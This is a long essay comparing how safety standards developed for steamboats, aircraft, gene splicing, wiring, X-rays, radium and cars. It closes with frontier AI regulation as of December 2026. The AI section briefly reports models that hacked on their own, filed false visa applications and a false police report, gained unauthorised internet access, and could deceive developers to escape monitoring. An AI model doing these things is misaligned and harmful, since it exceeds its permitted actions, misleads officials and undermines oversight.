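The *Henry Clay* was also one of many steamboat disasters. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* lists seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. Voteview's *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303* records that the House passed the bill on 25 August by 147 votes to 27. The *Henry Clay* fire may have hurried that vote, but it was not the source of the bill's provisions.

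East-coast shipowners tended to oppose the bill, while western owners wanted a better inspection system that they did not have to pay for directly. Western owners also wanted the government to license engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing would have shifted some of the cost of training and stopped rivals from saving money by hiring incompetent men.

The new law specified what inspectors had to check. Builders had to use iron plate of a set thickness, stamped with its maker's name and grade. Each boiler needed two safety valves, one locked out of the crew's reach. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. A weak boiler would leak during this test, when it held no steam that could scald anyone.

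Inspectors now had to know their trade, and they received a salary instead of a fee from each owner. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee them. This board first met in October 1852, two months before the law took effect, and immediately began writing more detailed rules. Local inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a licence without persuading a jury.

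### Did the 1852 law work?

Langlois and colleagues calculated the rate of steamboat explosions on the western rivers relative to the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The rate fell by 93 per cent between 1825 and 1851, mostly without effective regulation, as builders and crews learned from experience. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. After 1852 the rate dropped well below its earlier trend. Their estimates imply that there would have been about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if that trend had continued, but there were only 47.

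This probably overstates the law's effect. The projected rate for 1853 was higher than the actual rate in either of the two previous years. A new kind of pump, which kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still, had also spread just before the law passed.

White is less impressed by the 1852 law, and reports 28 explosions in the five years before it and 28 in the five years after. The rates and distances in Langlois and colleagues imply about 68 before and 29 after, so the sources differ mainly on the period before the law. Langlois and colleagues used fuller directories of lost boats, so the fall in explosions is probably real.

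Detailed rules could also be wrong. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats. The device used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheated boiler. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, writes that the guard apparently worked badly, and that engineers resented it as a threat to their control of the machinery. Their opposition ended its use by the early 1860s.

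The deadliest accident produced the slowest response. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 died. The boat was certified to carry fewer than 400. A mechanic had wanted to replace part of a leaking boiler, but the chief engineer allowed only a patch. The existing rules, if properly enforced, would probably have kept the boat in port, but the army had insisted on loading it. Congress did not overhaul the system until February 1871, when it put the inspectors under a single supervising inspector general.

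Steamboats still support the idea that visible deaths matter. In 1851 boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about 8.4 people per 100 million person-miles, counting passengers and crew. In 1937 traffic accidents in the United States killed 14.7 people per 100 million vehicle miles, or roughly 7 per 100 million person-miles if the average car carried two people. The danger per mile was similar, though the steamboat figure leaves out deaths from sinkings and fires. Congress set design rules for boilers 45 years after steamboat service began, but took 72 years to do the same for cars. A boiler explosion could kill a hundred people in front of a whole town, while car crashes killed a few at a time. Congress's power over navigation was also already well settled, so visibility is not the only difference.

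### Aircraft: an industry that wanted rules

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. In September 1908 a propeller broke while Orville Wright was demonstrating an aeroplane to the US Army, and the crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. American makers sold their first aeroplanes in 1909. Connecticut began licensing pilots in 1911, but few states followed, and a pilot could leave a small state's jurisdiction within minutes.

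After the First World War the government sold off training planes cheaply. Pilots known as barnstormers bought them and toured the country, performing stunts and selling rides. Their crashes often happened in front of a paying crowd.

These accidents hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. Airlines needed passengers, bank loans and affordable insurance, but a careful company could not easily prove that it was safer than a barnstormer, because the public tended to judge flying as a whole. A federal licence would set careful companies apart. Vaccine makers had wanted licensing for much the same reason in 1902. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, remarked that it was unusual for an industry to ask for regulation.

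Even so, Congress took seven years to act. Bills introduced from 1919 stalled, largely because some members wanted to put military and civil flying under one department. Others distrusted federal interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states. Britain, where no such dispute between states and nation arose, had national rules by 1920.

A military disaster helped break the deadlock. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 men, and Colonel Billy Mitchell accused the leaders of the Army and Navy of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to examine all of aviation. It advised Congress to regulate civil flying separately from military flying, which removed the main obstacle. The Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, contained nothing that would have prevented the loss of the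 airship.

The Act required the Commerce Department to license commercial pilots, inspect aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. An aeroplane needed a certificate of airworthiness before it could carry passengers or goods between states for pay. This was close to premarket approval, and stricter than the later system for cars. In return, the government took over the cost of lighting and marking air routes.

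Companies' support did not guarantee tough enforcement. The department had to promote aviation as well as police it. After several fatal airline crashes in the 1930s, including one that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, critics blamed this double role for lax supervision. Congress moved the work to a new agency in 1938.

### Recombinant DNA: rules before any injury

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a much easier way to splice genes, so many other laboratories could soon try similar work.

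In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have defied it.

About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk, using two kinds of barrier:

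- Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. It ranged from ordinary clean practice to sealed rooms with filtered air.
- Biological containment used bacteria too weak to live anywhere else. One strain, developed soon afterwards, needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply.

Some participants wanted no outside rules. Near the end of the meeting, lawyers explained that a laboratory worker who fell ill could sue, and this seems to have made a strict agreement more attractive.

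The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and banned the most dangerous experiments. Nobody had been injured, and the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, did not go on sale until 1982.

Several conditions made such early action possible. Few laboratories used the technique, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Most of the American laboratories depended on NIH grants, so the agency could enforce its rules by withholding money, without a new law. Containment also gave researchers a way to continue, which made a temporary pause easier to accept. The people who saw the danger controlled the experiments themselves, whereas factory owners had decided how the radium dial painters worked.

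Commercial pressure was also still weak. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, only in April 1976. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though most firms said they would follow them. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

Critics objected that the scientists had decided a public question among themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for considering the risks, but complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but other people had at least as much right as the scientists to an opinion on those questions.

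In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents who were not experts in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council made the recommendations law in February 1977. The residents had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which weakens the claim that the subject was too technical for outsiders.

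NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment. Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to make dangerous. In one test, scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake.

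He was right that the rules delayed some harmless research. But in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later suggested the danger was small, and NIH could loosen guidelines more easily than Congress could have repealed a statute. Nobody knows whether the guidelines prevented any injuries, and if the danger was as small as those experiments suggest, they may have prevented none.

### The dates for all three

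| Date | Steamboats | Aircraft | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1807 | 1909 | 1982: human insulin |
| First known harm | 1816: the *Washington* | 1908: Thomas Selfridge | None by 1976 |
| First written standard | 1838 nationally; some states earlier | 1911: Connecticut | 1976: NIH guidelines |
| First law | 1826: Alabama | 1911: Connecticut | 1977: Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| First binding safety requirement | 1838: inspection | 1911: pilots in Connecticut | 1977: Cambridge, Massachusetts |
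| | 1852: detailed boiler rules | 1926: national rules for pilots and aircraft | |

The first national steamboat law came 31 years after the first commercial sale, and the first law that worked came 45 years after that sale. National rules for aircraft came 17 years after the first sale. For recombinant DNA, the guidelines came six years before the first medicine was sold.

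## Which features went with fast and slow standards

The table below compares the five main cases. X-ray machines and radium have two columns each because each was sold to two very different groups of buyers. A "product rule" here means a binding rule on the product itself, not a labelling law or a rule for users, such as a speed limit.

| | Patent medicines | Electrical wiring | Automobiles | X-rays: clinics | X-rays: shoe shops | Radium: dial paint | Radium: tonics |
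|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1865 (national trade) | About 1880 | 1896 | 1896 | 1920 | 1913 | By 1914 |
| First known harm | By about 1850 | 1881 | 1899 | 1896 | 1896 (X-rays in general) | 1922 | 1932 |
| First written standard | 1906 | 1881 | 1901 | 1913 (US: 1922) | 1946 | 1929 | 1938 |
| First law | 1906 | 1884 | 1901 | 1968 | 1948 | None by 1941 | 1906 |
| First binding safety requirement | 1906 labels; 1938 product | 1885 street wires; 1895 indoors | 1901 drivers; 1968 car design | 1974 | 1948 | None by 1941 | 1938 |
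| Years from sale to written standard | 41 | 1 | 5 | 17 (US: 26) | 26 | 16 | 24 |
| Years from sale to product rule | 73 | 15 | 72 | 78 | 28 | Over 28 | 24 |
| Years from harm to written standard | About 50 | Under 1 | 2 | 17 (US: 26) | 50 | 7 | 6 |
| Years from harm to product rule | Almost 90 | 14 | 69 | 78 | 52 | Over 19 | 6 |
| Trigger | Press exposés; then the Elixir deaths | Fires in insured mills | Fear of speeding; then a rising toll and a scandal | Injuries to doctors; then faulty televisions | Dose measurements | Deaths and lawsuits; then war orders | Elixir deaths (another product) |
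| Who wrote the first standard | Congress | Fire insurers | Connecticut | German radiologists | A private standards body | Labor Department | Congress |

Some of these figures depend heavily on which dates are used. Counting from the first English medicines in the colonies would add well over a century to the delays measured from first sale, and the 15 years for indoor wiring come from a city that acted early. The column for shoe-shop X-ray machines counts from the first X-ray burns, because the first reported injury from the machines themselves came after the first standards. Household appliances have no column because there is no agreed first injury.

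### How the order changes with the date

The order from fastest to slowest by first written standard is wiring, cars, dial paint, clinics, tonics, shoe shops and medicines. The order by product rule is wiring, tonics, shoe shops, cars, medicines and clinics, and dial paint still had no product rule in 1941. Only wiring has the same place in both rankings. Cars drop in the second because Connecticut's speed limits were a written standard but not a product rule. Clinics drop to last of the six ranked because doctors governed themselves by voluntary rules for half a century.

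The country matters too. German radiologists wrote rules 17 years after X-ray machines went on sale, but American radiologists took 26 years, as long as the American shoe trade. The doctors had more excuse for the delay, because they were still discovering the danger, whereas the first shoe shop bought its machine 24 years after the first reported burns.

Tonics and ordinary medicines became subject to proof of safety on the same day in 1938, 24 years after tonics went on sale and 73 years after ordinary medicines did. The delay was shorter for tonics only because they went on sale later. A later product can be covered by a law, an agency and a method of measurement that already exist because earlier products harmed people. Colour televisions are an extreme case, with a binding radiation limit less than three years after a manufacturer admitted the fault. A short delay is therefore weak evidence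 that anyone was especially alert.

### Who bore the losses

Early written standards mostly came from people who bore the losses and could impose rules. Fire insurers paid for burned mills and could refuse to insure a mill. X-rays burned doctors' hands, and the doctors' societies could tell members how to work. In most of the slower cases, the losses fell on people with no control over the product, such as babies, shoe salesmen, and patients who drank radium.

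Cars and dial paint fit the pattern less well. A state legislature regulated drivers within five years of the first sales, though it paid for none of the harm, and the Labor Department published guidelines for dial painters after 16 years. Dial-paint companies eventually paid for some of the harm through lawsuits, and most stopped lip-pointing before any standard required them to. Liability changed their factory practices but did not produce a rule that bound other employers.

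Paying for losses was also not enough by itself to make insurers write safety rules. Steamboat insurers paid for boiler explosions and then stopped covering them. Car insurers paid for crashes, but they could earn back the money from premiums and investments, and motorists could hardly replace their own steering columns. An insurer seems to write safety rules only when doing so is cheaper than excluding the risk or charging for it, and when the customer can comply, as mill owners could by replacing their wires.

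Such rules also tend to protect whoever wrote them. The insurers' first wiring rules did not cover electric shock, and the American X-ray handbook of 1931 dealt mostly with protecting doctors and staff.

Early voluntary standards may even have delayed binding ones. Clinics and household appliances both had respectable private standards but no federal ones until the 1970s. In 1959 car manufacturers told Congress that existing private standards made government ones unnecessary. In wiring, however, the voluntary standard helped bring about binding rules, because city inspectors needed a text to enforce and insurers had already written one. A voluntary standard can give legislators a reason not to act or a text to adopt, and these cases do not show how to predict which.

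### Visible harm and measurable harm

Latent harm went with slow standards for dial paint and, to some extent, for clinics, where cancers appeared decades after the burns. Wiring fits the same pattern, since insurers could see a fire at once and standards came quickly. Cars are the clear exception, because everyone could see a crash but national design rules took 72 years.

Police reports recorded crashes as drivers' mistakes, so people could not see the part the car had played. Cars therefore fit the pattern if the feature is how easily people can trace an injury to the product, rather than how soon the injury appears. This revised version is probably closer to the truth, but almost any feature can be made to fit seven products if we redefine it after finding exceptions.

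Leaded petrol is not in the table but offers a check on it. It made up 90 per cent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976 (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). Our World in Data reports that people worried about its health effects for much of the first half of the century, but the first clinical studies showing harm came only in 1969. Many countries began phasing it out in the 1970s. The delay looks like a simple case of latency, with rules following soon after proof.

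Kovarik puts more weight on money. He says the industry ignored early warnings and, as the product became more profitable, financed scientists willing to support it. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that pays for research can influence how long the evidence stays uncertain. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, American companies fought the lead rules even after the clinical studies, taking the case up to the Supreme Court, where they lost.

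Each year of delay also does more harm when a product's effects take years to appear. By the time the first victims fall ill, many later victims have already been exposed. The European Environment Agency says asbestos and ozone-depleting chemicals had set up decades-long "pipelines" of harm before anyone could have acted. By contrast, the agency's chapter on leaded petrol reports that children's blood lead levels fell quickly after the phase-out, although the fuel had put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe at its peak in the mid-1970s.

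The ability to measure a hazard explains what kind of rule was written better than when it was written. Committees could set numerical limits for X-rays only after they had the roentgen, and for radium in the body only after Robley Evans could detect it reliably. But German and British radiologists wrote useful rules about shielding before they had a unit of dose. Chemists could detect morphine in soothing syrups, and officials counted traffic deaths every year, yet standards were slow to follow. Inspectors could have measured the dose from shoe-shop X-ray machines in roentgens from about 1930, 16 years before anyone set a limit for them.

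### Deaths in groups and the standing of the victims

Laws often came soon after a disaster killed many people, as they did after the antitoxin and vaccine deaths of 1901, Elixir Sulfanilamide and the *Moselle* explosion. Cars killed far more people, but only a few at a time, and Congress took decades to set safety standards for them.

This pattern does not extend to voluntary standards. No mass death preceded the wiring rules of 1881 or the first X-ray rules. A large death toll also does not guarantee a quick law. The *Sultana* disaster killed more than 1,700 people in 1865, but the overhaul of steamboat inspection came almost six years later.

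The victims' social status also seems to have affected how quickly standards came. Doctors who used X-rays had enough status to regulate themselves. Dial painters were young factory workers, and their employer could dismiss their complaints for years. The death of one rich customer, Eben Byers, did more to end the trade in radium drinks than years of painters' deaths. But that trade was also small and dispensable, so his status doesn't fully explain why it ended.

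Motorists are harder to explain on this view. By the late 1950s there were some 80 million American drivers, presumably including most members of Congress, and they had about as much political weight as any group could have. But political weight mattered when somebody organised people around the product, and drivers did not think of themselves as victims of car design. Babies had no votes, yet women's organisations campaigned on their behalf in 1906 and again in the 1930s.

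### Public trust, agencies and unfinished bills

An industry that loses customers whenever a competitor hurts someone has a reason to want rules. Vaccine makers, airlines and X-ray doctors were in this position, but patent-medicine makers in 1902 were not.

By the 1930s the drug, food and cosmetics industries also had to worry about public trust, to a degree. Cavers, who helped draft the 1933 drug bill, thought they could probably have fought it much harder. They held back because their sales depended on consumer goodwill, which they had built through years of costly advertising and which he called "a sensitive plant". Killing the bill might have convinced customers that the companies had something to hide, and another campaign for a law would have followed anyway. The companies therefore tried to get a law that looked adequate but changed little.

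Concern for public trust may lead an industry to accept a law, but not necessarily a strict or early one. Cavers believed that important parts of the trade would have supported a considerably milder bill. Airlines that wanted regulation still waited seven years for it.

Pending bills and existing agencies did little to start the process of setting standards. Food and drug bills were pending in Congress for 27 years before the 1906 law and for five years before the 1938 law. A bill to require safety devices in cars failed in 1958. Wiring and clinical X-rays got early standards with no government agency behind them. Preparation mattered more once the politics had changed. For example, the government's 1965 purchasing list helped officials write the first federal car standards within months.

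### What a disaster adds

Histories of the 1938 Act often present it as the direct result of the elixir deaths. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, treat this as an instance of a much older and broader "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In a description they quote from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, people protest, and elected officials respond with a law. Rothenberg presents this as an alternative to capture theory, in which regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control.

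The critical events that scholars cite vary widely. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists the sudden gas leak at Bhopal, India, alongside the slow accumulation of thalidomide birth defects, Upton Sinclair's novel, and Nader's work on cars. If the definition is broad enough to include both a novel and an epidemic, it is hard to imagine a safety law that had no critical event.

Carpenter offered his own explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A former FDA employee summarises it in the magazine Asterisk. On this account, the agency and its allies in Congress were the main cause of the 1938 and 1962 drug laws, because they controlled how the public understood each crisis. The press at first paid limited attention to the elixir deaths, since most of the victims were African-American men. Then a report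 co-written by the Department of Agriculture described the death of a young white girl, and public sympathy moved Congress to act.

The thalidomide story was even less spontaneous. In the summer of 1962, a reform bill that the FDA had helped write was failing in Congress. In what Carpenter calls "a carefully timed leak", Senator Estes Kefauver's staff gave a *Washington Post* reporter the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who had refused to approve thalidomide. The paper published it in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October.

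The evidence for 1962 is strong, because the leak explains why the story appeared when it did. The account of 1937 is weaker. Of the 105 dead whom Akst counts, 71 were adults, so African-American men could have been a majority only if they were at least three-quarters of the adults. Cavers notes that both houses of Congress had passed resolutions asking for the government's report on the deaths, so Congress was paying attention before the report could have influenced anyone. Asterisk also says the FDA sought power to approve drugs before the disaster, but the 1933 draft did not include that power, though individual officials may have wanted it.

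Still, Carpenter's argument helps separate three possible effects of a disaster. A disaster might persuade a legislature to act at all, bring forward a law that was coming anyway, or change what the law requires. The New York wire deaths had another effect, which was to lead officials to enforce an existing law.

| Event | Interval before action | What already existed | What the event probably changed |
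|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | 73 days | A bill the Senate had passed | Timing |
| New York wire deaths, 1889 | Days | A law of 1884 | Enforcement |
| Antitoxin and vaccine deaths, 1901 | About 8 months | Makers willing to accept licences | The decision, timing and content |
| Loss of the *Shenandoah*, 1925 | About 8 months | Aviation bills since 1919 | Timing |
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | 9 months | A bill in its fifth year | Content, perhaps timing |
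| Thalidomide publicity, 1962 | 3 months | A failing reform bill | Timing |

Disasters most often affect when a rule is passed, and the rule may not address the disaster that prompted it. The 1962 drug law, passed after thalidomide, required proof that a drug works. But thalidomide was unsafe, and the 1938 law already allowed the FDA to block drugs for safety reasons.

The elixir deaths are the clearest case of a change in a bill's content. The pending bill required no test before sale until after the deaths, which changed only that part of it. According to the FDA's official history, public outcry both reshaped the drug provisions and carried the bill through Congress, but the first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

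Carpenter also points to how officials act during a crisis. The FDA recovered nearly all of the elixir, which showed Congress that the agency could be trusted with a larger job. In 1838 Congress had no such agency to put in charge of steamboats.

### Studies of bans and warning signs

In *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021) found no strong relationship between how early a country adopted one regulation and how early it adopted others. They compared the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and the years in which they required drivers to wear seat belts. A country's level of economic development was also often a poor guide to how early it acted.

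The same country can regulate a weak or willing industry earlier than a strong one that opposes regulation. Britain had national powers over electricity supply in 1882 and rules for aircraft by 1920, well ahead of the United States, but it lagged behind the United States and Japan on leaded petrol. The Oxford Lead Symposium attributes this delay, which the government justified by citing scientific uncertainty, largely to pressure from industry.

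The result therefore suggests looking for the causes of delay in each product and the interests around it, more than in a country's wealth or general competence. But the study compares countries' dates with one another, not with the date when a product first went on sale, so it cannot show whether even the earliest country was slow. The date of a ban may also reflect how much it would cost the country, since one that made no asbestos could ban it cheaply. And Coad and colleagues treat a quick response to harm as a sign that a country's innovation system works well, which is true only if the rule is good.

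Work that starts from disasters is less systematic. In *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts, which studies past technologies for comparison with AI, lists twelve events or kinds of event that activists cited when demanding new policy. They come from six fields, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops and medical experiments. The list grades each event by the harm it did and its relevance to the policy demanded.

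The amount of harm an event caused was a poor predictor of the policy response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, but it was one of two events that preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops and, eventually, a near-moratorium on them. Covid-19 killed millions, but the suspicion that it had escaped from a laboratory led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research.

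Relevance looks like a more promising predictor of whether policy followed. All eight events that the list grades as highly relevant led to some policy. The two with no clear result, the suspected laboratory leak and extreme weather, were graded as having unclear and moderate relevance, respectively. But whoever graded the events already knew the outcomes, and an event can look more relevant once a law has followed it. AI Impacts also warns that it researched some examples much less thoroughly than others.

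The European Environment Agency's case histories, 34 of them by 2013, each begin with the first plausible early warning, then trace where the knowledge came from and what societies did with it (Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). They therefore don't start from a famous disaster, but most are still cases in which the response came late.

### How much seven products can prove

The table has only seven products, but seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so many explanations will fit the products equally well. Wiring, for example, had visible harm, measurable current, a paying insurer and a lighting industry worried about its reputation, so we cannot tell from the speed of its standards which of these mattered.

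Comparing similar products helps a little. Clinics and shoe shops both used X-rays, so the physics doesn't explain their different histories. But they also differed in who was hurt, who owned the machine, and how useful the image was. The time from first sale to binding rules was 50 years shorter for shoe-shop machines than for clinical ones, and one likely reason is that nobody could make a good medical case for keeping the shoe-shop machines.

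Disasters also look more influential when they are common, because a law passed at any time is likely to follow one closely. Seven deadly boiler explosions occurred in the eight months before the steamboat law of 1852, or about one every 35 days. If Congress had picked a date for the law at random, the last explosion would have been about 35 days earlier on average. President Fillmore signed the law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned. The fire may well have hurried the final vote, but the short interval is not evidence that it did.

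The same reasoning applies less strongly to the elixir, because poisonings on that scale were rare. The text of the law is better evidence than the short interval, because Congress added a clause that would have stopped that particular product.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns disasters that led to no new rules. Historians of regulation start from laws and look backwards for causes, so they seldom write about these disasters. Without a full list of disasters, nobody can calculate what share of them leads to a rule.

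### Speed and quality

Quick rules varied in quality. The steamboat law of 1838 did not measurably reduce explosions, and Britain's early speed limits were set before light petrol cars existed but went on to restrict them. But the vaccine law of 1902, which was also quick, was one of the strictest drug rules of its time.

Slow rules varied just as much in effectiveness. The 1906 drug law was weak despite its long preparation, whereas the 1968 car standards drew on two decades of crash research and probably saved many lives. But padding, seat belts and better door locks could have saved some of the several hundred thousand people who died on American roads during those two decades.

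The better rules all had something specific to check, such as a test pressure for a boiler, a current for a wire, or a quantity of radium in a breath sample, and someone competent to check it. Later correction also mattered. Engineers revised the wiring code for decades and eventually covered electric shock, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules on gene splicing three years after issuing them. Even precise limits needed enforcement, since most of the shoe-fitting machines that inspectors tested exceeded the 1946 limit.

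A statute can also matter less than how an agency later interprets it. According to Asterisk, the 1938 and 1962 laws transformed the drug industry mainly through the FDA's interpretation. The agency defined the stages of a clinical trial and normally required randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Critics blamed these requirements for a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europeans before Americans. The lag has since disappeared, partly because companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund faster reviews. But those fees also led people to suspect that the agency had become too close to the industry.

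## Where safety standards for frontier AI stand in December 2026

Developers of frontier AI now have binding legal duties in the European Union, China and California. China also reviews chatbots before they reach the public, mainly for forbidden content. But no government has published a rule that requires developers, before selling a model, to prove to a regulator that the model will not cause a catastrophe.

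### First sale and first serious harm

OpenAI began charging for access to GPT-3, then the most capable language model on the market, in October 2020. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, and a year later it released ChatGPT, the free chatbot that made the technology widely known. The best date for first sale is 2020, because the delays for the other technologies also start with their first few customers (the automobile's starts with the sale of thirteen Duryea cars). Counting from ChatGPT would shorten every delay for AI by about two years.

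The date of first serious harm is much harder to settle. There are at least four candidates:

- A suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Earlier deaths, in 2023 and 2024, involved chatbots built on less capable models.
- A crime. In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state.
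- An attack that nobody ordered. In July 2026 an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. The incident, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, calls "unprecedented", prompted a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.
- False statements to officials. An Anthropic model under test submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department between May and August 2026, and another false report, about a homicide, reached the Philadelphia police. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the department processed none of the applications.

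Raine's death best fits the definition used for the other products. The conversations are well documented, though no court has yet decided what caused his death. But most frontier AI laws address a different danger. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No AI incident on that scale has happened yet.

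### Company frameworks and safety cases

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. This was the first written American commitment specific enough to count as a safety standard. Three developers had published joint advice on deploying language models in 2022, but it was very general. Anthropic published the first detailed company framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

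These frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests each new model and, if the model reaches the threshold, adds safeguards before going further. The company runs most of these tests itself and can rewrite the framework. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

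Some frameworks now include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon because, in trials, novices with the model did no better than novices without it. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and use it to change the design, while AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the danger at each stage of its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. It also describes a published template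 that uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing why that evidence is enough.

Engine designers know fairly well what they are building, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so some of the argument has to wait until then. A developer could still decide before training which data to leave out and which results would make it stop.

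OpenAI adopted safety cases after incidents of its own. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. These rules are stricter than most laws require, but OpenAI can change them.

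### What the law requires

| Instrument | In force | Main duty on the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Assess and register public services | Suspension of the service |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test models and reduce serious risks | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
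| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest published rules on severe risks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

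The Act does not explain in detail how to do any of this, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show that a developer complies with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may proceed only if the model's risk stays within that limit. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision. If a model contributes to a death, the developer has ten days to report it.

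This nearly requires developers to show that a model is safe. But the developer sets the limit and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still obey the Act.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes a company's commitments enforceable but sets few requirements for what they must contain, much as the 1906 drug law required only that a secret remedy match its maker's claims. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must notify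 the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign it only with changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

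Both state laws define an incident narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The 20 visa applications probably would not count as harm, because nobody processed them. A draft federal bill from June 2026 did not require actual harm, but it left out the deception clause.

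China acted first, with Interim Measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator tests a chatbot before the company can offer it to the public. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, companies prepare by building a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

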